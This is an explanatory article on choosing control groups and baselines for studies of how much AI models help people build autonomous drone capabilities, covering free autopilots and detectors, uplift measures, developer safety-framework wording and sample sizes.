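# Control conditions for drone uplift studies: what the comparison group should have when autopilots and detectors are free

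## What an uplift study compares and what public drone software does

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. The organisers set all participants the same task, give the model to some of them and compare the results. Developers and governments use these studies to judge whether a new model gives people abilities they did not have before, and what safeguards its release needs.

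Small drones are an awkward subject for an uplift study because free software already keeps them level, flies them along a planned route and finds objects in their camera images. Participants without the model can download all of this software, so they start with substantial capability. How much depends on what the organisers allow and how much of the software the participants get working.

### Random assignment, baseline and uplift

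An uplift study randomly assigns participants to a treated group, which has the AI model under test, or a control group, which does the same task without it. If participants chose their own group, the keener programmers might pick the model, and a better result could come from their keenness. Random assignment balances keenness, skill and free time across the groups on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance suggests that the model caused it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for such trials, lists ways in which that inference can fail. Control participants may use an AI model that the design excludes (contamination), a developer may update the model partway through the study, and treated participants may not use the model.

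What the organisers would really like to know is the counterfactual: what the treated participants would have achieved had the model not been available. Nobody can observe that, because nobody can do a task for the first time twice. The control group stands in for it. Its performance is the baseline, and uplift is the change from that baseline that access to the model causes. Here is an invented example, in which a simulated drone has to fly over a pasture and count the sheep:

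- Control group: 20 of 50 people finish the task, a success rate of 40%.
- Treated group: 30 of 50 finish it, or 60%, so the uplift difference is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points and the uplift ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.

The difference between two success rates and their ratio can disagree about which effect is larger. A rise from 2% to 6% triples the success rate but adds only four percentage points, while a rise from 60% to 90% adds thirty points but multiplies the rate by only 1.5. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no units, so readers can compare tasks that researchers score in different ways.

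Because success rates can't exceed 100%, a baseline of 40% caps the ratio of success rates at 2.5, however good the model is. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should plan to detect. That ratio is possible only if the baseline is 20% or lower, and a control group with good free software may well do better than that. A baseline of zero makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues read an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled people to do a task they could not do without it, and they want it to bring the highest level of scrutiny. In a drone study, a baseline of zero may also mean that the control group spent the whole session installing software.

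### What the model has to beat

Vaccaro and colleagues also give the definition that matters most for drones. For harmful uses, which researchers study through safe stand-in tasks, they define uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model "relative to open-source documents, search engines, and commodity software already available". Under this definition, control participants work with the tools people ordinarily have, because taking those tools away would artificially lower the baseline.

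"Commodity software" plays a small part in most of the research behind the definition. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or similar threats, one concerns cybersecurity, and none involves a drone or a robot. Anthropic's Project Fetch, which is not on the list, compared teams with and without an AI model on programming a robot dog. Off-the-shelf programs do fairly little of the work of drafting a laboratory plan, but they do nearly all of the flying when someone surveys a field with a drone.

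Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a run in which the model does the task alone. This run shows whether the treated participants added anything to the model's output or merely passed it on, but it is not a control group.

Other writers use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND apply it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which involves no human control group. The word also suggests improvement, but uplift is negative when a trial finds that a model made people worse at the task. The paper also criticizes many of the capability thresholds in safety policies for referring to increases in human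 ability without specifying whether the humans in the baseline have AI help. This omission matters in a drone study because the standard object detectors are themselves neural networks, so a control group "without AI" may still have AI tools. The phrase makes sense only if it means "without the model under test".

### The parts of a small autonomous drone

The flight controller is a circuit board on the aircraft that turns sensor readings into motor commands. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, a beginner's guide, lists the minimum sensors as a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer, plus satellite positioning or an equivalent for automatic flight. Many manufacturers sell these boards.

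The autopilot is the program on that board that turns the readings into the commands. It steadies the aircraft, handles takeoff and landing, follows a planned route or a pilot's control sticks, and can bring the drone home if the radio link drops. Two free autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, dominate, and both have been in wide use for years. The ArduPilot project dates its first public code to 2009 and claims more than a million vehicles. The Linux Foundation's statistics page *Autopilot & Flight Control Software* counts 5,685 contributors to ArduPilot and 9,910 to PX4. It also values PX4's software at $622 million and ArduPilot's at $43 million, but neither figure deserves much weight, because the gap is so wide for two programs that do much the same job.

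A ground station is a program on a laptop or tablet. It receives the drone's position and battery level, and it turns the user's clicks on a map into a route that it sends to the autopilot. For the sheep survey, the user draws a flight path over the pasture and presses a button. Mission Planner is ArduPilot's own ground station, and QGroundControl works with both autopilots.

A simulator replaces the aircraft and the air around it. The autopilot sends its usual motor commands, and the simulator computes how the drone would move and returns artificial sensor readings, including camera images where the task needs them. The autopilot runs the same code that flies a real drone, so ArduPilot can recommend simulation to teachers as a way for a whole class to crash and try again without hardware. PX4 starts its simulator with a single command. Simulation also lets trial organisers give every participant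 an identical aircraft and avoids injuries.

Many drones carry a second small computer, the companion computer, for work that does not belong on the flight controller. PX4's *Companion Computers* describes keeping core flight and safety code on the flight controller and running general software on the companion, which usually runs Linux. The companion receives autopilot data and camera images, and sends instructions to the autopilot or the camera. ArduPilot's *Companion Computers* gives the example of taking a photograph when the drone reaches a given position. The companion is ordinary hardware with no maintainer or licence in the sense that a program has, and its usefulness depends on the software people install on it.

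For a survey, that will include an object detector, which takes an image or video and draws a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. The best-known detectors belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Ultralytics publishes YOLO26, its current default, in five sizes that download automatically on first use. They are already trained on 80 classes of object from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Those classes include sheep but not molehills, so a small change in the wording of a task can determine whether the detector works immediately or needs training first.

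| Program | Job | Maintainer | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | Autopilot, with simulator | Open community of professionals and enthusiasts | GPLv3 |
| Mission Planner | Ground station | ArduPilot project | GPLv3 |
| PX4 | Autopilot, with simulator | Dronecode Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | BSD 3-Clause |
| QGroundControl | Ground station | Dronecode Foundation | Apache 2.0 or GPLv3 |
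| Ultralytics YOLO | Object detector | Ultralytics | AGPL-3.0 or a company licence |

All of the programs are available under open-source licences, which let people copy and modify them. The GPL family requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence, while the BSD licence requires little more than keeping the original copyright notice. Organisers can therefore save one version of each program and give every participant an identical copy. For YOLO, Ultralytics recommends the AGPL for education and non-commercial work and its own Enterprise licence for development and production, including internal tools, so a company that runs a study in-house should check which one applies. These terms come from ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)*, PX4, QGroundControl's *qgc dev guide* and Ultralytics.

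### Skill that people can download

A generation ago, getting a small aircraft to hold its position in wind took an engineer who understood control theory. Now a person who installs an autopilot can do it without that knowledge. ArduPilot says universities use its software so that their effort can go into their own research "rather than into writing an autopilot". A detector saves its user a similar amount of work on vision. A control group with these programs can do much of what a demonstration of an AI model on a drone task would show.

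Public drone software does much of the work, but not all of it. The rest is integration, which means choosing, adapting and joining separate programs so that they perform one task together. Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues (2026), of the National Research Council Canada, write in *aerial-autonomy-stack* that open autopilots are a robust basis for flight but typically lack higher-level autonomy out of the box. Developers often build detectors separately from flight control, and Panerati and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the connections between programs, where performance drops and information is lost. In the sheep survey, the autopilot can fly the route and the detector can find sheep in a photograph, but someone has to get the pictures from one to the other and avoid counting the same sheep twice. An AI model that writes code could plausibly help most with this integration.

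The same engineers have since narrowed the gap with a free framework that combines both autopilots, the Gazebo simulator and a YOLO detector. It gives ArduPilot and PX4 one shared set of commands for actions such as taking off, circling a point and landing. It ran on a single portable workstation, and in the best configurations simulated flights went about twenty times faster than real time. The engineers compare it with eight earlier open frameworks for developing or testing drone autonomy. Their evidence is from simulation, with outdoor trials still to come, and a framework for researchers may be too hard for a beginner. Still, a control participant who finds it and can run it skips much of the work the model was supposed to help with.

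Downloading the software is also not enough to train a detector on a new kind of object. Ultralytics describes three steps, the first of which is to prepare a set of labelled images. In a discussion under the Ultralytics documentation, a user who wanted to detect cracks in brickwork reported labelling about 540 images three times without settling where a crack ends. The software ran without difficulty, but the user had trouble judging what to label. The company's forum gave detailed advice on this for free, so the baseline should include that kind of help as well.

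### What a reader can get wrong

The control group could have anything from only the hardware manuals to everyday tools, including other developers' AI models. If a summary of a drone study reports a large uplift without naming the control, readers will probably conclude that the model supplies an ability the public lacks. But if the control group had manuals and no internet, some or perhaps most of the gap may come from ArduPilot and YOLO, which the treated group heard about from the model and the control group could not get. A search engine might have closed that gap. Alternatively, the control group may have had the software, and the model helped people complete the integration that had stopped everyone else. That would be much more serious, but readers cannot tell the two cases apart from the uplift figure alone.

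A marginal uplift may mean that the task left the model nothing to do, rather than that the model is weak. If the task is to fly a route over a field, the autopilot does it for both groups, and the result won't reflect even excellent skill at connecting a detector to an autopilot. A high baseline also limits the uplift, since a model can add at most ten percentage points when 90% of the control group succeed.

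"No uplift" is the easiest result to misread, partly because a small study can miss a large effect. If 20 of 50 people in the control group succeed, as in the earlier example, and 22 of 50 in the treated group do, the difference is four percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +23 points, so the data are compatible with a model that helps a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of past studies in which one model has a ratio of 1.7 marked "not significant", but that does not show that the model made no difference. They ask for samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. When a study finds no effect, they also want an equivalence test, in which the researchers state in advance how small an effect counts as negligible and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

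A large sample does not remove the ambiguity about what help the control group had. If its members secretly used the model under test, both groups had the same help and the study measured very little. If the design allowed them another developer's current model, a finding of zero uplift means that the two models are about equally useful for counting sheep, and both may be very useful.

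## Deciding what the model is to be compared with, and as of what date

What the control group should have depends on the decision the result will inform. If a study finds that a new model gives zero uplift over a rival's current model, its developer has most of the answer to whether releasing it would change anything, but the result is almost useless for finding out whether AI helps people build autonomous drones. Organisers who choose the control group's tools before identifying the decision may get a result that doesn't help with it.

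Organisers can give the control group whatever people would have in the situation the decision-maker is comparing the model with.

### Four decisions

If a developer holds back a finished model, people can still use ArduPilot, YOLO, other companies' AI models and the developer's own older models. For a release decision, control participants should therefore have whatever tools they would normally use as of the planned release date, including other developers' current AI models (an everyday-tools control). A small uplift then means that release would add little to what people can already do. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is often irreversible, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer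 planning an open-weight release also needs to estimate how long others would take to publish something as good.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer has promised to treat as a reason for stronger safeguards. The threshold's wording already defines the comparison, so a study of whether a model crosses it should follow that wording. If the threshold refers to the tools of a past year, giving the control group this year's chatbots will shrink the measured uplift and may hide that the model has crossed the threshold.

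Researchers or a ministry may instead want to know how much AI as a whole has changed who can build drone autonomy. The treated group should then have all the AI models that people use, and the control group should have no general-purpose AI model. If the control group gets drone software from 2021 and the treated group gets today's, the difference between them will include several years of other people's work on autopilots and detectors as well as the effect of AI models. YOLO26 and the framework that Panerati and colleagues published in 2026 would both count as "AI progress" in such a study, though the framework is mostly ordinary engineering. Giving both groups today's public drone software (the free autopilots, simulators, ground stations and detectors, with their manuals and forums) removes that problem. The organisers still have to state that both groups keep the detector, even though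 it is a neural network. The question of who can build drone autonomy also affects recruitment, because an average across all participants could hide a large gain for beginners and none for experienced programmers.

A government considering a rule to restrict access needs to know what people would still have under it. A rule against one company's hosted model leaves every other model available. A rule against all hosted models above some level of ability leaves open-weight models, including the copies already on people's computers, and probably models hosted abroad. The control group should have those remaining models along with public drone software. A control group with no AI would make the rule look more effective than it could be, because the measured difference would include abilities that people would keep.

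| Decision | What the control group should have | As of when | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release one model | Whatever participants normally use, including other developers' AI models | The planned release date | What people would gain that they cannot get elsewhere |
| Declare a capability threshold crossed | The tools that the threshold's wording names | The date in the wording, if it has one | Whether the model meets the developer's own definition |
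| Judge how far AI has changed who can build drone autonomy | Today's public drone software and no general-purpose AI model | Today for the drone software, before general-purpose chatbots for AI | The combined effect of all AI models in use |
| Restrict access | Public drone software and every AI model that the rule would leave available | The date the rule would take effect | What the rule would take away |

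Decisions about release and restriction need a moving baseline, which the organisers renew as public tools and models improve. A question about AI as a whole needs a fixed-date baseline, in which at least the AI models are limited to those that existed on a stated date. A study with two control groups can serve two decisions, but it needs more participants. A single control group chosen as a compromise, such as one given a two-year-old chatbot because it was cheap to provide, may match none of the four.

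### How developers word the comparison

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That baseline predates ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022, so a new model can reach the threshold even if it is only slightly better than last year's.

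OpenAI uses a different date for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The High threshold for cybersecurity has no date and refers to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations. "Existing" could mean when OpenAI wrote the policy or on the day of the test. Under the second reading, each capable model that a rival releases leaves fewer bottlenecks for the next model to remove.

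OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law, also uses both dated and undated comparisons. Its middle tier for chemical and biological risk repeats the comparison with 2021. Its lowest tier is for models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no year given. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so a model might offer little beyond a current search engine but a great deal beyond the tools of 2021, and would then fit both tiers. Presumably the higher tier should apply, but a study whose control group had only a current search engine could not show that the model belonged there.

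OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including a cheaper one, as High in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI explains elsewhere that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A study that informs such a decision must be able to rule out an effect, so the upper end of its confidence interval matters more than its central estimate.

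The 2021 wording may not last. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The company said that much of the document dates to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI kept using the old levels through the autumn. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level and linked to the 2025 framework, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows the same rating in use on 5 November. Anyone who designs a study around one of these thresholds should record which version of the text they used.

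Anthropic has changed the wording of its thresholds more than once. An earlier version of its policy set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's summary gave no comparison for "significantly help". Two research teams could test the same model against that threshold, one giving its control group a library and the other a rival chatbot, and both could claim to have followed the text. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that document in 2026 and puts its thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. It described the threshold for automated AI research in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress, and in April Anthropic published a clearer definition after readers found the language ambiguous. A doubling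 implies a baseline, but someone has to decide which years to use for the normal rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to that threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Additional" also implies a comparison, but the definition does not specify the tools or the year. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize the companies for carrying out these commitments with incompatible tasks, criteria and reporting practices, which makes their results hard to compare. Different baselines would make the results even harder to compare, even if the tasks were identical.

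None of these policies has a threshold for drones or other conventional weapons. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists five areas for research, and only one of them, nuclear and radiological, is about a type of weapon. Its criteria make it unlikely to add drones. A tracked risk must involve harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. Free autopilots were in wide use before 2021, so most of what a hobbyist can do with a drone is not net new. But the criterion also covers scale, cost and the type of person involved, so an old ability that spreads to many new people could in principle meet it.

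From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy extends its ban on weapons development to software that operates weapons and to arming drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*. The policy governs what customers may do with the models, but it sets no level of ability or baseline that a study could use. The organisers of a drone study therefore have to define their own comparison, and they can follow OpenAI's biological threshold by specifying the people, the tools and the year.

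### Marginal risk and the reply to it

The case for comparing a model with what people already have is usually based on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to that from existing technology. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), during a debate over whether governments should limit open-weight models. They proposed that anyone who claims a danger should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without such models, show evidence of what the models add, judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research mostly could not establish how large the marginal risk was.

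With drones, this reasoning keeps a regulator from blaming a chatbot for abilities that ArduPilot already gives people. Restricting a model that adds nothing also does harm, because farmers and surveyors lose a useful tool while everyone else who wants the same ability gets it elsewhere.

OpenAI has written a version of this reasoning into its framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. The capability threshold for biology keeps its 2021 baseline even then. OpenAI thus uses a fixed date to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, and a moving baseline to decide how much good its own safeguards can still do. Keeping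 the two separate is sensible, but the least careful developer still determines the minimum safeguards for everyone who follows this rule.

The main objection to marginal risk is that "what already exists" includes the previous model, so no single comparison shows the total effect of many small improvements. In an invented example, 30% of participants using public drone software and no AI model complete a task, such as the sheep survey that combines counts from overlapping photographs. Six successive models then each raise the success rate by five percentage points, bringing it to 60%.

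| Model | Success rate | Uplift difference over the previous model | Uplift difference over the fixed-date baseline of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 40% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 45% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 50% | 5 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 55% | 5 points | 25 points |
| 6 | 60% | 5 points | 30 points |

Each of the six models raises the success rate by only five points over its predecessor, but together they have doubled it from 30% to 60%. The uplift ratio is even less helpful, because it falls from 1.17 for the first model to 1.09 for the sixth although each adds the same five points. If the developers had agreed to treat any gain below ten points as negligible, all six models would have passed that test.

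The sample sizes required make these steps even harder to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study with the 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly 2,300 to 2,600 people in each group to detect one five-point step, but only about 65 in each group to detect the rise from 30% to 60%. Six honestly reported studies of single steps, with 50 people in each group, would most likely all find "no significant difference".

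The fixed-date baseline catches the accumulation but is a poor guide to what to do about any particular model. Suppose a seventh developer releases a model no better than the third, with a success rate of 45%. Its uplift over the fixed-date baseline is 15 points, but people can already reach 60% with the sixth model, so withholding it would protect nobody. After a few years nearly every competent model will be far above a 2021 baseline, and the measurement will no longer distinguish between them. The comparison also gets harder to run over time, because the organisers have to imitate an older internet for participants who are used to the current one.

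Which baseline is right depends largely on whether anyone can still withdraw the earlier models. If the first five models in the example are open-weight, their 25 points are permanent, and a government deciding about the sixth can affect only the last 5 points. If companies host all six, a government could restrict them together, so the full 30 points are the right measure of what is at stake. Much the same applies to a developer that released all six, since its own earlier releases raised the baseline that makes the latest one look small. Reporting uplift over both the tools available at the fixed date and current tools requires an extra control group, which seems worth the money for a developer with a series of similar models.

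### How soon open-weight models date a baseline

The baseline moves, so it has to be renewed, and open-weight models offer a rough guide to how often because nobody can withdraw them. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

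Suppose a study tests the best closed model available on the day its design becomes final, and gives the control group the best open-weight model available that day. If open-weight models lag closed ones by three months, an open-weight model about as good as the one under test should appear three months later. After that, people no longer need the closed model to get the advantage the study measured. If recruiting, running and analysing the study takes four months, the result will be out of date a month before publication. With a one-year lag, it would stay current for eight months after publication. In general, a result stays current for the lag minus the time from final design to publication, which organisers can work out before they recruit anyone.

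If open-weight models trail hosted models by about three months and a government takes a year to restrict hosted models, open-weight models will have caught up with the model that prompted the restriction about nine months before it takes effect. The restriction may still delay access to later models by about three months each. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders could do in that time.

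A constant lag between open-weight models and the newest model can also hide the accumulated uplift. If the six invented models come out three months apart, the best open-weight model always matches the one before the newest. A study that gave its control group that open-weight model would find five points of uplift at every release and miss the total of thirty. Giving the control group an older or open-weight model is therefore reasonable for deciding whether to restrict a new model, but it is a poor way to judge the effect of AI as a whole.

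Epoch's estimate is an average over general benchmarks and may not hold for drones. An open-weight model could match a closed one on mathematics and still be worse at long tasks that use tools, such as finding out why a detector receives no images from a simulator. A downloaded model also needs a computer that can run it. The three-month estimate is best used as a guide to how often to check, and a small trial on the actual task can then show how the newest open-weight model compares.

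Rerunning the whole study each time would be impossible. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models advance week to week while a large human study can take months. They propose using past trials to estimate how uplift changes with a model's scores on public benchmarks, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passes a limit set in advance. For this to work, the past trials need the same kind of control group. If some gave their control participants only a search engine and others gave them an open-weight model, the estimate would mix model progress with differences between the control groups.

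### Writing the comparison into the claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a standard sentence for reporting results, with blanks for the population, the task, the kind of AI access assigned, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual, the study period, and the scope beyond which the result needs more evidence. According to the paper, a claim that does not fit this form usually goes further than its study allows. The counterfactual blank is the useful one for drone studies, because a claim like "the model raised success by 20 points" leaves it empty.

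"Compared with no AI" doesn't specify the control group's software, its help with installation or the date. In their standard for benchmark tests, McCaslin and colleagues say that a report should describe its human baseline and how the researchers obtained it, or explain why there is none and offer another comparison. They also cite claims that a model is "above human average" that don't define which humans. A drone study needs at least that much detail about its control group's tools.

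For the invented sheep survey of the previous section, a complete claim might read as follows:

> Among 100 adults who could program but had never flown a drone, being assigned access to model X for one six-hour session raised the share who completed a simulated sheep count by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 39). The control group had open web access with AI tools blocked, and the November 2026 versions of ArduPilot, QGroundControl and YOLO26 already installed. Further evidence is needed to show whether the result holds for real aircraft, other tasks or experienced drone developers.

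Whether this evidence is strong enough also depends on the decision. The p-value is about 0.046, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of less than 0.005 for novel causal claims. Vaccaro and colleagues accept 0.05 because missing a dangerous effect in a safety study is worse than raising a false alarm. A developer deciding on safeguards might reasonably act on the sheep result, while a researcher writing about how AI has changed drone building should probably wait for a larger sample.

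Readers can use the description of the control group to judge whether the result bears on a decision. Here, the result supports a claim about what model X adds to public drone software for people with no other AI, but it is little evidence of whether releasing model X would change anything. If the control group had used whichever AI models they normally use, the same 20-point difference would be a serious reason for the developer to hesitate.

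## Measuring what people can do with public drone software alone

An autopilot's manual shows that it can fly planned routes, but not how many of fifty beginners could get it to do so within six hours. Organisers also need to know which parts of the task users must do themselves. If they find out only during the trial, they may waste everyone's time on a task that the whole control group finishes, or one that nobody finishes. They can check beforehand with a small test in which nobody has an AI model, which takes a few people a few days.

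### How to run the test

One example is a harmless simulator task in which a drone has to find a coloured marker in a field and hover above it. The organisers would work through these steps before recruiting anyone for the trial.

1. List the subtasks and decide how to score each one. A scorer should be able to judge it from a flight log or a recording without knowing who produced it. RoboNation, a nonprofit that runs the yearly Student Unmanned Aerial Systems (SUAS) competition, required aircraft in 2025 to come within 50 feet of each waypoint (a position on the planned route). The marker task needs a similar tolerance for "above".
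2. Write next to each subtask the public program that does it, with the version and the page of the manual that describes the feature. If no program does the subtask alone, list the programs that could do it together.
3. Ask an engineer who knows drone software to attempt every subtask without AI, in the time that participants will have.
4. Separately, ask people at the participants' level to do the same, without the engineer's notes.
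5. Record each success or failure, how long it took, the pages the tester used and the point where a failed attempt stopped. Note any AI help as well, including AI-written answers in search results, which a tester may read without meaning to.

A beginner who cannot get camera images to the detector will never reach the subtasks that depend on them, so the organisers will learn only about the earliest obstacle. They can avoid this by giving the beginner a working version of the part that failed. But then nobody has done the whole task unaided, so the organisers have to estimate that success rate or measure it with other people. Suppose three subtasks are hard, and beginners complete each one 70% of the time when everything before it works. If success on one subtask doesn't depend on success on another, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, will finish the task. The real figure is probably higher,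 because people who are good at one subtask are usually good at the others. With a baseline that high, the trial could never show the uplift ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example.

The engineer needs to complete a subtask only once to show that it is possible with public software. A single beginner's failure shows very little, so the organisers need several beginners. If three attempt a subtask and all fail, the success rate among people like them could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). That limit falls to 45% if five out of five fail, and to 26% if ten out of ten fail. Five to ten beginners are probably enough to sort the subtasks, but far too few to serve as the trial's baseline.

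### Three classes of subtask

With the results, the organisers can put each subtask in one of three classes:

- Done on installation: most beginners complete the subtask with the programs as they downloaded them, by following the manual and without writing code.
- Done after integration: public programs contain the pieces, and the engineer gets them to work together. Beginners may or may not manage it.
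- Not done by public software: the engineer fails within the time limit.

If the software has a feature but most beginners can't get it to work from the manual, the subtask that depends on it belongs with those that need integration, because a model could help. If participants have to install the software themselves, the organisers should score installation as a subtask separate from flying.

"Not done" also depends on the time allowed. An engineer who fails in six hours might succeed in a month, so it helps to give the engineer a longer second attempt at each failed subtask and report both results. Otherwise, when a treated participant completes one of these subtasks, the organisers may conclude that the model provides an ability that public software lacks, when it only saved a few weeks.

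Since the model has nothing to add where everyone in the control group succeeds, uplift can appear only in the subtasks that need integration and those that public software does not do. Here is an invented trial with ten subtasks, which shows what happens when the organisers mix the classes together:

| Subtasks | Number | Control group's success rate | Treated group's success rate | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
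|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done on installation | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| Done after integration | 4 | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 |
| Not done by public software | 2 | 0% | 20% | 20 points | Infinite |
| All ten together | 10 | 52% | 68% | 16 points | 1.3 |
| The six that leave room for uplift | 6 | 20% | 47% | 27 points | 2.3 |

The easy flying subtasks pull the overall difference down to 16 points. Adding ten more would lower it to 8 points, even with the same model and participants. This can happen unintentionally, because an organiser who writes subtasks from the autopilot's list of features will end up with many that the autopilot does by itself.

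The same subtasks can also inflate the effect. Suppose half the control group never gets the autopilot running, while the model helps every treated participant install it. The control group's success rate on the four flying subtasks falls to 50%, which alone adds 20 points to the overall difference, more than all the other subtasks contributed. The model did help, but a one-click installer would have helped just as much. Reporting each class of subtask separately lets readers see which of these effects produced the overall number.

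### Sorting the marker task

A provisional sorting, before anyone has run the test, might look like this:

| Subtask | Public tool | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Take off and hold position | ArduPilot or PX4 | Done on installation |
| Fly a search route over the field | Autopilot and ground station | Done on installation |
| Return and land if the radio link drops | Autopilot | Done on installation |
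| Get camera images to a detector | Separate programs, or a ready-made framework | Done after integration |
| Recognise this particular marker | Detector, after training on labelled images | Done after integration |
| Hover above the marker | Autopilot, plus a program the participant writes | Done after integration |
| Find a marker known only from a written description, among similar objects | Detector that accepts descriptions in words | Not done reliably |

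The evidence for the flying subtasks is good. According to *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (2021), PX4 signals before takeoff whether the aircraft is ready, works out its state in flight from the sensors and records a log, which scorers can also use. *Autopilot & Flight Control*, a student team's web page about its ArduPilot drone, reports 30 autonomous flights over a year with 600 waypoints and a 100% hit rate. The team measured this itself and gives the average miss only as "negligible". It also spent that year tuning and testing, so beginners with a new aircraft would probably do worse. In a simulator they can use the aircraft models that come with the autopilots, which should remove most of the tuning.

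According to *ROScopter* (2026), a paper on a new research autopilot, PX4 and ArduPilot support onboard computers very well, but users develop the application code that runs on them. Even specialists have to do work to integrate the software. When Panerati and colleagues built their free framework, they wrote their own software to carry pictures from the simulated camera to the detector. They also had to find compatible versions of all the programs, and they point out that developers miss version mismatches when they test each program in isolation.

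The framework saves its users that work, but it needs an NVIDIA graphics card, which many laptops lack. Developers also still have to write the program that decides what the drone does with a detection. An organiser who supplies suitable computers may therefore move the camera subtask from "done after integration" to "done on installation".

The marker subtask is harder to classify. None of the 80 classes that YOLO26 detects by default is a coloured marker, so participants would have to train it or write a simple rule that looks for the colour. A 2023 school robotics contest in Slovakia set a task of similar difficulty. *Using Programmable Drone in Educational Projects and Competitions* (2024) reports that the drone had to follow a line and react to coloured shapes, for example by climbing at a red circle and descending at a blue one. Entrants first attended a workshop, run by the challenge's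 author, where they learned the methods and tried some of them on a test track. It is therefore reasonable to ask beginners to write a colour rule, at least after some teaching. The rule would probably fail if the field also contained a tarpaulin of the same colour, which is up to the organisers.

### What detectors miss from above

Most free detectors were trained on ground-level photographs. In drone images, objects are small and seen from above, so a detector that recognises cars by their wheels may be shown only a roof. VisDrone, a public collection of labelled drone images, is commonly used to measure this effect. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that Cascade R-CNN, a standard detector, performs 50% worse on VisDrone than on two collections of ground-level photographs.

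Newer detectors let the user name the object in words, so in principle they need no training for a new kind of object, but they still struggle with aerial images. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects, places its boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) reports that a version of YOLO that accepts words scored 8.59 on VisDrone, and 12.2 after training on aerial images. *OS-W2S* (2025) tested another such detector, Grounding DINO, on a newer aerial collection with a more lenient score, which accepts any box that overlaps the correct one by at least half. Grounding DINO scored 7.7 untuned and 17.8 after aerial training, and still missed most of what a person would want it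 to find.

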